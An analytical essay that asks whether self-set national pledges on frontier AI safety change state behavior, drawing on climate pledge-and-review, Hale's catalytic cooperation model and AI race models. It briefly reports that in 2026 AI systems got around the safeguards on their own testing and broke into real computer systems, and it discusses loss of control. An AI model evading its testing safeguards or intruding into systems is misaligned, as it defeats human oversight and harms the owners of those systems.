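# Self-set national pledges on AI safety: which mechanisms could make them change behavior

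## Self-set pledges and the national AI safety pledges made so far

In a self-set pledge, a government chooses what to commit to and faces no penalty if it falls short. The best-known examples are the pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which each country decides how far to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Since 2023, governments have made similar pledges about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The dangers that concern them include AI helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

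No international body can compel the United States or China, where companies develop most frontier models, to address these dangers. That leaves pledges that governments set for themselves. Governments usually keep such pledges, but it is harder to tell, and more important to know, whether the pledges change what they do.

### From one pledge to the next

Under pledge-and-review, states publish self-set pledges, report on them, have others examine them, and pledge again. Climate negotiators turned to this system after binding targets had failed. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialized countries, averaging a 5 percent cut from 1990 levels, and none for developing countries. *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics* (Falkner, 2016) describes how negotiations over a successor became a fight over how to divide the burden. At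 Copenhagen in 2009, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, gave up on negotiated targets and agreed that countries would make voluntary pledges instead. The Paris Agreement then built a procedure around voluntary pledges.

Each government submits a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a document that states its climate target and usually the measures for meeting it. Every two years, it reports on its emissions and progress. Technical experts check the report and other governments question the country in an open session, but neither group rules on whether the target was high enough. Every five years, the parties assess their collective progress, as they first did in 2023, and each then submits a new pledge, which under the treaty should go beyond the last one. A compliance committee can ask why a country failed to submit a pledge or a report,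 but it cannot consider the pledge's content or punish anyone.

A party is therefore legally bound to pledge and to report, but it may promise as little as it likes. In Falkner's account, the hope was that international comparison and some "naming and shaming" would raise the pledges over time. There was reason for doubt from the start, since the first round of pledges implied 2.7°C of warming even if every government kept its word, above the 2°C limit that governments had agreed in 2010.

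### High compliance and shallow cooperation

Political scientists had argued about this gap long before Paris. In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that states comply with most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states choose which treaties to sign and what to write into them. If governments mostly promise what they already meant to do, compliance will be high whether or not the treaty has any effect. Downs and his colleagues therefore measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, so cooperation is shallow when an agreement requires little beyond that baseline.

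Let *P* be what a state promises, *A* what it then does, and *B* what it would have done without a pledge. The state complies if *A* is at least as large as *P*. Its behavior change is *A* − *B*, which does not include *P*. Suppose one government would have tested four new AI models a year without a pledge. It pledges to test four and tests four, which is full compliance with no change in behavior. A second government would have tested one. It pledges to test eight and tests five, so it breaks its pledge and still tests four more than it otherwise would have. Ranking the two by compliance would place the first government higher, even though only the second changed its behavior.

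Falkner notes that the industrialized countries collectively met their Kyoto targets while global emissions kept rising. Russia and other post-Soviet states cut emissions without any effort because their industries had shrunk after the collapse of communism. The Kyoto targets were binding, so binding targets can also require little change in behavior, although a government can set such a target more easily when it writes its own pledge.

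The second step in the 1996 paper's argument is harder for defenders of pledges to answer. In many areas, each state does best if the others cooperate and it does not. Deeper agreements give states more to gain by cheating, so they need heavier punishment to hold. It would follow that self-set pledges, which carry no punishment, can support only cooperation that demands little of the states making them. But this reasoning assumes that each state's interests are fixed and that only the threat of retaliation restrains it. Defenders of pledges reject that premise and argue that a pledge may change how hard it is to act, what governments believe, or who has influence at home, so that a government comes to want more than it did when it signed. Thomas Hale's model of catalytic cooperation, in which early action by willing actors makes later action easier or more attractive for others, is one worked-out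 version of that reply.

Defenders of self-set pledges point to four mechanisms. Mobilization occurs when voters, groups, legislators or officials at home use a pledge to press their government to act. A pledge can also create a focal point, a salient option that actors choose because each expects the others to choose it. Learning occurs when policy changes because reporting and review show what works, what it costs or how large a risk is. Ratcheting means that successive pledges become more ambitious and do not weaken.

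Whichever mechanism is at work, an observer has to estimate *B*, which cannot be observed directly. This is difficult even for emissions, where long statistical series exist. For AI, a simpler test has to come first, which is whether any state named an act, a date or a sum. If a promise names none of these, observers have no *P* to check, and domestic critics have very little to hold against the government that made it.

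### The summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

The first AI Safety Summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, including the United States and China, the two main frontier host states (countries in whose jurisdiction companies develop frontier AI). Russia did not sign. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm, and that they should work on the problem together. Their most concrete undertaking was collective. Nearly 30 governments agreed to establish a scientific network to monitor advances in the field, The Logic reported. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. They did so on their own initiative, since the declaration did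 not require any country to found one.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent to link their safety institutes. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement that covered, among other things, the level at which a model's risks become severe. China signed none of these. (Companies made separate commitments at Seoul on their own safety policies.) The plan to link the institutes led to a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. On severe risks, Britain, the co-host, said that countries hoped to have proposals ready for discussion ahead of the next summit, in France. This was roughly the closest the summits came to setting a deadline. The French summit's declaration contained no thresholds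 for severe risk, and there was no review that would have required anyone to explain why.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the subject had widened. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as published by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration, with safety as one adjective in a list. It includes some specific initiatives, such as a platform for public interest AI and an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, but none concerns dangerous capabilities, and no state took on a safety task of its own. The 61 first signatories included China, France and India, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris : 61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA*. The United States and Britain did not sign, and U.S. Vice President J.D. Vance warned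 in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

The United States signed again a year later, when more than eighty countries, including China and Britain, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration contained general aims and voluntary initiatives, but no safety task with a deadline for any signatory. Four summits are too few to establish a general rule about how the number of signatories relates to how much a declaration requires. Still, both frontier host states signed at Bletchley and at New Delhi, and neither declaration required anything specific of them.

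### The Call for Control

The tone changed in the second half of 2026, after AI systems got around the safeguards on their own testing and broke into real computer systems. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders signed it at the launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and they represented 20 states and the European Commission. Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any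 "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

The Call is far more a demand than a pledge. It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain levels of capability. The signatories are governments and UN members, so in a sense they were addressing one another, but no leader committed to doing any of this by a set date or with a set budget.

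Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objected to the whole approach. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement takes years to negotiate, while the European Union and the United States could already enforce existing law against the leading developers. This is a practical form of the shallow cooperation objection, because a government that does not use the powers it has can sign a call for new ones without changing what it does.

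### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Seven weeks later Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video link, and on 9 November some of them signed a further text. Early reports differ on who signed. Using Canada's announcement, BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, counted six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day after the meeting, lists nine of each. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

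Five of the nine states had already signed the Call for Control. Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore had also signed the Call but are not among the nine. China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, but his government did not sign either.

The text has more substance than its predecessors. States, researchers and developers together commit to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. On serious incidents, they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. All signatories also commit to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities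 have set or recognized. How much this requires depends entirely on those standards, and it requires nothing where an authority has neither set nor recognized any.

Very little of this falls to governments alone. They commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. A parliament or a journalist could check whether a given state has done so, but the commitment has no deadline. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that policy makers had committed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, but in the Dutch government's text they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that do so.

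Developers committed to rather more than states did. They pledged to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. No state or company named a date or a sum of money.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's contents. He complained in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it has no teeth and no people to do the follow-up. Self-set pledges are unenforceable by definition, but the review half of pledge-and-review provides follow-up, and states could add it without agreeing to any penalty.

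### Promises by companies, promises by states

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 shows how easily the two kinds of promise are confused. After a meeting with Trump, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking into other systems, to accept outside evaluation, and to have an independent board-level committee review reports on the controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

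This accord places duties on companies, although the American government convened it and lent it the president's authority. Even if all six companies keep every commitment, the government will not have fulfilled any pledge of its own, because its part is to leave them to police themselves. The accord is national policy in one respect, since Duball presents it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The accord and the Paris Declaration also bind largely different firms, with only Anthropic and OpenAI signing both.

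Individual governments have made some specific promises outside the summit texts, each naming an action and either a date or a sum of money. The Australian Government said it would establish an AI safety institute in the first half of 2026. Canada's 2024 budget set aside 2.4 billion Canadian dollars for computing infrastructure, AI adoption programs and a safety institute, and the institute opened that November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Canada has also put 150 million into the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, Karadeglija reports.

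Observers can check whether such promises are kept, which the declarations do not allow. The depth of the promises is harder to check. The 2.4 billion covers far more than safety, and the share for the institute alone cannot be worked out from it. A safety budget by itself also reveals little about a government's direction. In the autumn of 2026, Canada also announced an investment of 1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, as Global News reported. Because these announcements are not part of a common procedure, no other government is responsible for asking Australia whether its institute opened on time or what it plans to do next.

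### Proposals for a Paris-style agreement

The AI texts cover only part of the first step of the climate procedure. They are mostly joint declarations, so their wording has to suit the least willing signatory. No government has to submit its own pledge on AI safety, no one reviews what governments have done, and no date is set for a second round. The repository planned in the Paris Declaration would hold findings about companies' models but no reports on what states did.

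Treaties have not produced much either. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024 and would be the first binding international treaty on AI, but no signatory had ratified it by March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026).

Several people have proposed borrowing from the climate regime. Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, calls for an "AI Paris Agreement" in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, a 2026 essay in Pearls and Irritations. She admires how the climate agreement combines voluntary commitments with regular updates, measurement and mutual pressure. She would add the testing and verification used in nuclear arms control, because states that do not trust one another need a substitute for trust. Her agreement would contain common definitions of frontier models,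 thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting, protection of model weights (the files that hold a trained model's parameters) and independent testing of dangerous systems. Technical bodies would strengthen these measures over time, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

That last element takes her proposal well outside pledge-and-review. A government that expects consequences for missing a pledge has a reason to promise less or not join. States adopted the Paris procedure because the major powers would not accept imposed emissions cuts, and Palacio's plan would need the United States and China to accept that kind of outside constraint on AI.

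Jared Perlo, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same history. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) treats the climate conferences mainly as a warning, because governments needed 21 of them to reach a "meager pact" with non-binding cuts and do not have that long to act on AI. He wants states to start on binding, enforceable agreements at once, and at least to have draft text ready for when the risks become concrete. He also recognizes that the analogy is limited, since greenhouse gases come from everywhere while only a few countries control frontier AI, and the competition between those countries is partly military in a way the climate talks were not.

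One argument for the looser design is still that individual pledges let states oversee models in different ways, which a uniform treaty would not. The prime minister of Japan, one of the November signatories, made a related point. Sanae Takaichi stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Whether individual pledges would also change what states do depends on how well the four mechanisms work for AI, where conditions only partly match those of climate policy.

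### Four conditions of AI policy

AI safety has few organized supporters, so a government that lets a pledge lapse has little to fear from them at home. Companies hold most of the expertise about frontier models, and according to Duball, Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex systems. The technology advances so fast that a pledge may concern last year's models by the time anyone reviews it. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, also treat frontier AI as a matter of national security. Palacio writes that each of these two countries believes falling behind would leave it vulnerable.

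## When self-set pledges can change behavior, and which AI safety actions fit

These four conditions matter more for some safety measures than for others. When a government publishes a good method for testing models, it makes the next government's work easier. But if it stops its companies from training new models, it may only make the next government more tempted to let training continue. Defenders of the Paris Agreement have a theory that helps distinguish the two cases.

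Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, set out to explain why many countries, cities and companies had taken costly climate measures over two decades with no guarantee that anyone would follow. Under the usual theory of collective action, they should have waited.

### Two payoff formulas

The usual theory concerns a good that everyone shares, such as a stable climate. Hale writes a state's payoff from contributing to it as

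*g*(*A*) = *v*[*P*(*A*)] − *c*(*a*)

These letters are separate from the *P*, *A* and *B* used earlier for compliance. Here *a* is the state's own contribution and *A* is the sum of all contributions. *P* converts that sum into an amount of the shared good, such as degrees of warming avoided. The state places a value *v* on that amount, its own contribution has a cost *c*, and *g* is what it has left.

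Each contributor pays its own cost, but everyone enjoys the result. If the cost exceeds the value for most states, none of them acts unless enough others do. Once others act, a state can free-ride, enjoying the result without paying for it. This is the tragedy of the commons, and the standard remedy is a binding agreement like the Kyoto Protocol, with monitoring and a penalty for falling short.

Hale adds a term:

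*g*(*A*) = *v*[*P*(*A*)] − *c*(*a*) + *b*(*a*)

The new term, *b*, is the benefit a contributor keeps for itself. A city that replaces coal power gets cleaner air whether or not other cities do the same. Economists call these joint goods because one action yields both a public and a private benefit. If *b* is larger than *c*, a state will act regardless of what others do.

States also differ in how much they value the benefits of acting and in what acting costs them. A small island values avoided warming far more than a temperate inland country does, and Costa Rica can use its rivers to generate clean electricity cheaply. Even if the average state has no reason to act, in Hale's model action can start with only a few unusually willing states.

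Those few matter because early action makes later action more worthwhile, an effect called increasing returns. In the formula, *c* falls as *A* grows, while *b* and *v* rise. Hale's main example is wind power. Between 1970 and 2000, Germany spent 1.9 billion dollars on wind research and subsidies, California 986 million and Denmark 709 million, and the cost of wind power fell by 85 percent. China and Texas were soon installing more of it than California. Knowledge also spreads between countries, and China drew on foreign expertise to design its emissions trading system. New industries then lobby for climate policy.

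A tipping point can follow. At first, a state gains more from abstaining than from contributing, and the difference is the payment or penalty needed to make it contribute. Increasing returns narrow this gap as other states contribute more. Once contributing becomes the better option, the state acts without any inducement, and its action lowers the cost for the next state. The process stops if the next state needs a much bigger push than the last one supplied, so Hale does not claim that tipping is assured.

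Hale's formula needs one correction before anyone puts numbers into it. He says that a state will prefer to act whenever *v*[*P*(*A*)] + *b*(*a*) exceeds *c*(*a*). But a state that doesn't act still enjoys whatever others provide, so the test should count only the extra shared benefit from the state's own contribution.

### Where the model applies

Hale names three conditions. First, actors' preferences must vary widely, with at least some willing to go first and actors on average having little to gain from free-riding. Second, earlier action must change the costs and benefits of later action. Third, many different actors must be able to affect the problem.

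Many issues do not fit the model. A country that takes in refugees does not make it cheaper for its neighbor to do so. Only governments can change tariffs. Hale says nuclear proliferation falls outside the model because free-riding there has a high "cost/benefit". He does not elaborate, but the reason is clear enough. A state that arms while its rivals abstain gains an advantage over them.

Hale later narrowed the claim even for climate policy. The 2018 working paper attributed the three features to the whole problem of cutting emissions, but the journal version, *Catalytic Cooperation* (Hale 2020), attributes them only to "important elements" of it. In an article for Good Authority (2020), he also counted the lack of penalties among the Paris Agreement's limits, and expected countries and industries that depend on fossil fuels to fight harder as the threat to them grew. If climate policy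 has to be assessed part by part, so does AI safety, where the measures have less in common.

### A reporting system, in numbers

Suppose five governments are each considering a system for companies and public bodies to report serious AI incidents, so that others can guard against similar ones. In this illustration, the first system costs 10 units to build. Each system already running makes the next one 2 units cheaper, because its owner publishes the forms, software and legal definitions. The cost never drops below 4 units, because every country has to hire its own staff.

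| | Extra shared benefit | Private benefit | Net gain if built alone | Cost when its turn comes | Net gain then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 6 | 6 | +2 | 10 | +2 |
| State 2 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 10 | +1 |
| State 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 6 | +1 |
| State 4 | 1 | 4 | −5 | 4 | +1 |
| State 5 | 1 | 1 | −8 | 4 | −2 |

States 1 and 2 build immediately at full cost. State 3 would have lost 3 units by building alone, but the cost is now 6, so it gains by building. Its system lowers the cost to 4, and State 4, which would not have built at 6, builds too. Nothing in the model leads State 5 to build.

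No pledge has appeared so far. States 1 and 2 would have built their systems anyway, so a promise to build them would be shallow cooperation. The early *action* was catalytic, but that doesn't mean a pledge would be.

A pledge could still change the outcome. Without one, States 1 and 2 might have kept their forms and software private, and State 3's cost would have stayed at 10. In that case, a promise to publish them brings State 3 in. Falling costs also give states a reason to delay. State 2 gains 1 unit by building at once but 3 by waiting for State 1 to finish, and State 1 also does better by going second, so each may wait for the other. A pledge with a deadline makes the delay visible, and a little embarrassment at home may outweigh the 2 units saved by waiting.

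### Whether safety work pays for itself

All this depends on some government gaining enough from safety work to begin it alone. There are good reasons to think some would. Hospitals, banks and ministries hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so a country with credible testing may adopt AI sooner. Testing can also protect the country that does it. If a government's testers find that a new model can break into the software its power companies use, those companies can repair the software before criminals get a comparable model. After the break-ins of 2026, a finance minister would probably find this benefit easier to appreciate than a slightly lower risk of global catastrophe.

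Skeptics can reply that much of the benefit goes to other countries. If one country's institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, every user gets the fixed model, including users in countries that tested nothing. Buyers may care more about price and performance than about safety. Those who do want reassurance may be as satisfied by a superficial test as by a thorough one. And when Vance warned in Paris about killing a growing industry, he was in effect claiming that *c* is large.

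The two sides are partly thinking of different harms. A cyberattack on a hospital hurts the country the hospital is in, and the government that prevents the attack gets most of the benefit. Loss of control over a very capable system would hurt everyone, so whoever prevents it gets only a fraction of the benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this for competing AI companies. When there are three, each takes account of only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A country's own benefit from prevention is therefore likely to be weakest for the harms that most worry the summit governments.

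Large private benefits would not show that pledges work either, because a government that enjoys them will test anyway. A pledge can make the most difference when a government, like State 3, is almost willing to test and a little more publicity, information or help would be enough to make it do so.

### Restraint in training, in numbers

The same arithmetic gives a different result when the contribution is restraint. Suppose State 3 is considering a one-year halt to training any model more capable than those it already has. In this example, again with illustrative figures, its halt brings a shared benefit of 3 and a private benefit of 1, since it gains time to study its existing models. While its rivals race, halting costs it 6 in lost ground, for a net loss of 2. If States 1 and 2 then halt, State 3 can take the lead by continuing to train. Halting now means giving up that lead, so the cost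 rises to 9 and the net loss to 5. The first movers have made State 3 *less* willing to join them, because *c* rises with *A* instead of falling.

Does restraint by others really raise the reward for racing? That depends on how much it hurts to lose. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, model two rival states that either race toward superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work) or pause to make it as safe as possible. A state's expected payoff is

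*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *p* is its chance of winning, *s* is the chance that its own system stays under control if it wins, and *r* is the same chance for its rival. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, and *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. For a state that pauses, *s* is 1. For a state that races it is 0.85, so racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure that the paper bases on surveys of researchers.

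In this example, two states are equally capable and the winner gets everything (*W* = 1). At the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty, a racing state beats a pausing one 82 percent of the time. The formula then gives a state these payoffs.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
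| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When losing control is exactly as bad as a safe win is good, a state gains by racing whether or not its rival pauses. The rival's pause reduces this gain from 0.22 to 0.07, the opposite of its effect on State 3. In this model, a state racing against another racer is mainly trying to avoid defeat, and a rival that pauses is less of a threat. The pause still collapses because the state remains better off racing.

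At *C* = 3, each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. A joint pause becomes stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6, but a state would pause while its rival kept racing only if *C* exceeded about 8.9. If the states are unequal, the leader may instead fear catastrophe enough to pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

Much of the dispute over whether AI is a race is about which column describes the world. One camp sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each state's best choice even though both would prefer a joint pause. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in this spirit that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The other camp, which Roussel and colleagues trace to work by Katzke, Futerman and Young, sees a trust dilemma like the middle column, where each side would stop if it could be sure the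 other would too. The camps disagree more about how governments rate the danger and how much they think the winner would get than about the logic.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments see the danger as increasingly serious, and cite opinion polls, expert statements, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. This is weak evidence. Neither signing the Bletchley Declaration nor founding an institute required any state to give up a lead, so neither shows whether a state would do so if asked.

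Models of companies give similar results, though they apply only loosely to states. Gan calculates how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Under a rule that slows every company equally, the month is worth taking if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, which is close to a quarter of a percentage point of catastrophe risk when that risk is small. A company in a race demands 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 is the ordinary cost of waiting for income, 0.005 reflects the danger that the company imposes on others and ignores, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for commercial leadership. So if all the companies promised to keep to the slower pace, each would gain by speeding up again, and Gan concludes that such a voluntary pledge "would not hold". The ratio deserves little weight, since Gan calibrated the contest by assuming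 that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. In this model, whether rivals speed up or slow down when one company holds back depends on how big the prize is.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more scope for restraint. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, the only pattern that can last is for the leader to wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last. Even under restraint, a firm that is behind races until it catches up with the leader. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to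 the United States and China.

A pledge alone can therefore do little. A state that gains from racing whatever the other does will break its pledge or never make one, and a state that sees enough danger to stop alone does not need one. A pledge could matter when each state would stop only if the other did, but each would then need evidence that the other had stopped, which a self-set pledge does not provide.

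### Sorting the safety measures

The entries in this table are inferences from Hale's three conditions, not measurements.

| | Do some states gain by acting alone? | Does early action help later actors? | Can many actors contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Yes | Yes, strongly | Yes, given access to models |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Support for poorer states | Only a little | Recipients yes, donors hardly | Yes |
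| Legal access for testers | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Model security | Yes, in frontier host states | Partly | No |
| Limits on development | Only if they rate the danger very high | No, and it may backfire | No |

Evaluation methods fit self-set pledges best, partly because they are still so poor. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that researchers do not yet know how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests, and that changing the prompt can shift a model's score considerably. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A binding treaty rule would therefore rest on tests that nobody fully trusts, whereas self-set pledges let institutes try different methods and copy what works with almost no effort. The tests require access to models, however, and companies control that access.

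Any country can collect incident reports from the hospitals, banks and agencies that use AI, and a shared warning system becomes more useful with each country that contributes to it. This part of incident reporting resembles the five-state example. But some of the most informative incidents happen inside developers' labs, before a model reaches any user, and only a government with authority over the developer can require reports of them. A pledge by Norway or Kenya would not cover those incidents, because requiring the reports would take a law in a host state or in a market too large for developers to abandon.

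For donors, helping poorer states build testing capacity looks like Hale's refugee example, since one country's gift does not make the next country's gift cheaper, and the donor gets little back beyond goodwill. But the aid can be catalytic for recipients. Hale reserves that term for aid that makes a government better at all its later projects, as opposed to aid that pays for a single project. Training a regulator's staff qualifies because it lowers the cost of every test they later run. A pledge suits such aid well enough because a sum and a date are easy to check, though a donor could relabel money it already meant to spend.

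Legal access for testers covers two different measures. The first is protecting independent researchers from being sued for probing a released model in good faith. This protection takes little effort to introduce, and other parliaments can borrow the wording, so a pledge could plausibly speed it up. The second, making developers open *unreleased* models to official testers, is harder. Few states have the leverage, and if a host state acts alone, its companies will object that foreign rivals face no such demand. Acting would be easier if the other host state promised the same.

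Model security means protecting model weights from theft. The private benefit is large, because a thief can quickly obtain what the owner spent a fortune to produce, so host states hardly need a pledge to see its value. They may still have too little of it, because a company weighs its own losses from a theft and not the harm that the thief might then do to others. Security efforts also do not add up across companies as emissions cuts do. If several companies hold models of similar power, a thief needs only the least protected one, so excellent security at the others does not make up for that weakness. Minimum standards with outside checks suit this problem better than promises of varying ambition. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of both information security and the models themselves, and would empower safety institutes to pause development if the risks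 were unacceptable.

Limits on development fail all three conditions in most circumstances, and are more like limiting nuclear arms than building wind turbines. The comparison is imperfect because an uncontrolled AI system would endanger the state that built it along with everyone else, which gives even a selfish government some reason to hold back. But unilateral restraint leaves a government exposed to foreign progress, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts it, whereas in a joint pause both countries continue safety research and neither concedes ground. The limits therefore need reciprocal terms and a way to check compliance. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states could begin by exchanging information on where their major data centers are and what their unreleased systems can do.

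Binding terms would not fully solve this problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers a treaty among the NATO states and China that has no means of stopping a violator, and finds that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The strength of that incentive depends on whether states with advanced AI still need to trade with the others, which Finke considers uncertain. Such a treaty would also be more fragile than a set of self-set pledges. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, every other major emitter reaffirmed its commitment, and Hale thinks this was because each had promised only what it wanted to do anyway. Similarly, Canada or Japan could still publish test methods if the United States refused to take part, but a Chinese limit on training that depended on an American one would fail.

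Pledges could thus help most with shared testing methods, users' incident reports, aid to poorer states and protection for independent testers. Even if they fully succeeded there, the race would continue and might speed up. In Gan's scenario, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of every company's computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. Companies offset some of the benefit by increasing their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. A common limit on speed, with safety research left at 5 percent, lowers the probability to 6 percent. These figures come from an invented scenario, and only their order is worth remembering.

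The easier measures might help make the harder one possible. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two rivals move from a race to a situation in which they could agree to stop when their own estimate of how bad losing control would be rises. Better evaluations and honest incident reports are the most likely way for governments to revise that estimate, though reassuring test results could lead them to lower it.

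## Mobilization: domestic pressure where organized support for AI safety is small

A government that has not changed its own estimate of the danger may still act if people at home put enough pressure on it. The Paris Agreement has no penalties and relies heavily on such pressure. Public reporting is supposed to give voters, courts and legislators the evidence they need to apply it. *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime* collects statements to this effect from the European Commission, the UN Development Programme and academic writers, and treats the connection as "widely asserted" rather than proven.

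### From a pledge to a cost

Suppose the Dutch government does nothing about the secure whistleblower channels it promised in the Paris Declaration. It will face consequences only if some group wants the channels, perhaps a union with members in technology companies. The union has to find out that the channels do not exist and have a way to put pressure on the government, such as a parliamentary question, a lawsuit, a newspaper story or an election campaign. Finally, a minister has to expect to lose something by ignoring the union. If any of these conditions is not met, the government can break its promise without consequences.

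The political scientist Xinyuan Dai, who studied the groups in the middle of this chain, argues that when some groups want a government to comply with an agreement and others do not, it leans toward those that can do it more harm. The supporters' strength depends on how many votes they can influence and how well they can tell what the government is doing. *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith 2024) cites her evidence from a treaty on cross-border air pollution, under which governments complied more when supporters had more electoral leverage and better information. An international review can better inform supporters, but it cannot give them electoral leverage.

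Beth Simmons made the best-known case for domestic pressure in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that human rights treaties put new subjects on a government's agenda, give people an argument to use in court, and encourage them to organize. She expected the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people have a reason to demand more rights and some chance of getting them.

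Her argument applies only partly to AI. Someone the police have beaten knows that a right is at stake, but the people a future AI system might harm do not know that they are the ones at risk. A ratified treaty may also give a judge a rule to apply. The AI declarations are political statements, so a court would usually need some other law to hold a government to one.

### What the climate experiments measured

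Tingley and Tomz tested whether criticism from abroad changes what people think of their own government in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022). In 2018 they asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. Some respondents read that it then passed no new laws, some that its laws cut emissions by 5 percent, and some that its laws cut emissions by the full 25 percent. Half of each group also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed. The table gives the percentage who approved of the government's actions.

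| | No foreign criticism | Foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17 | 16 |
| 5 percent cut | 64 | 42 |
| 25 percent cut | 73 | 70 |

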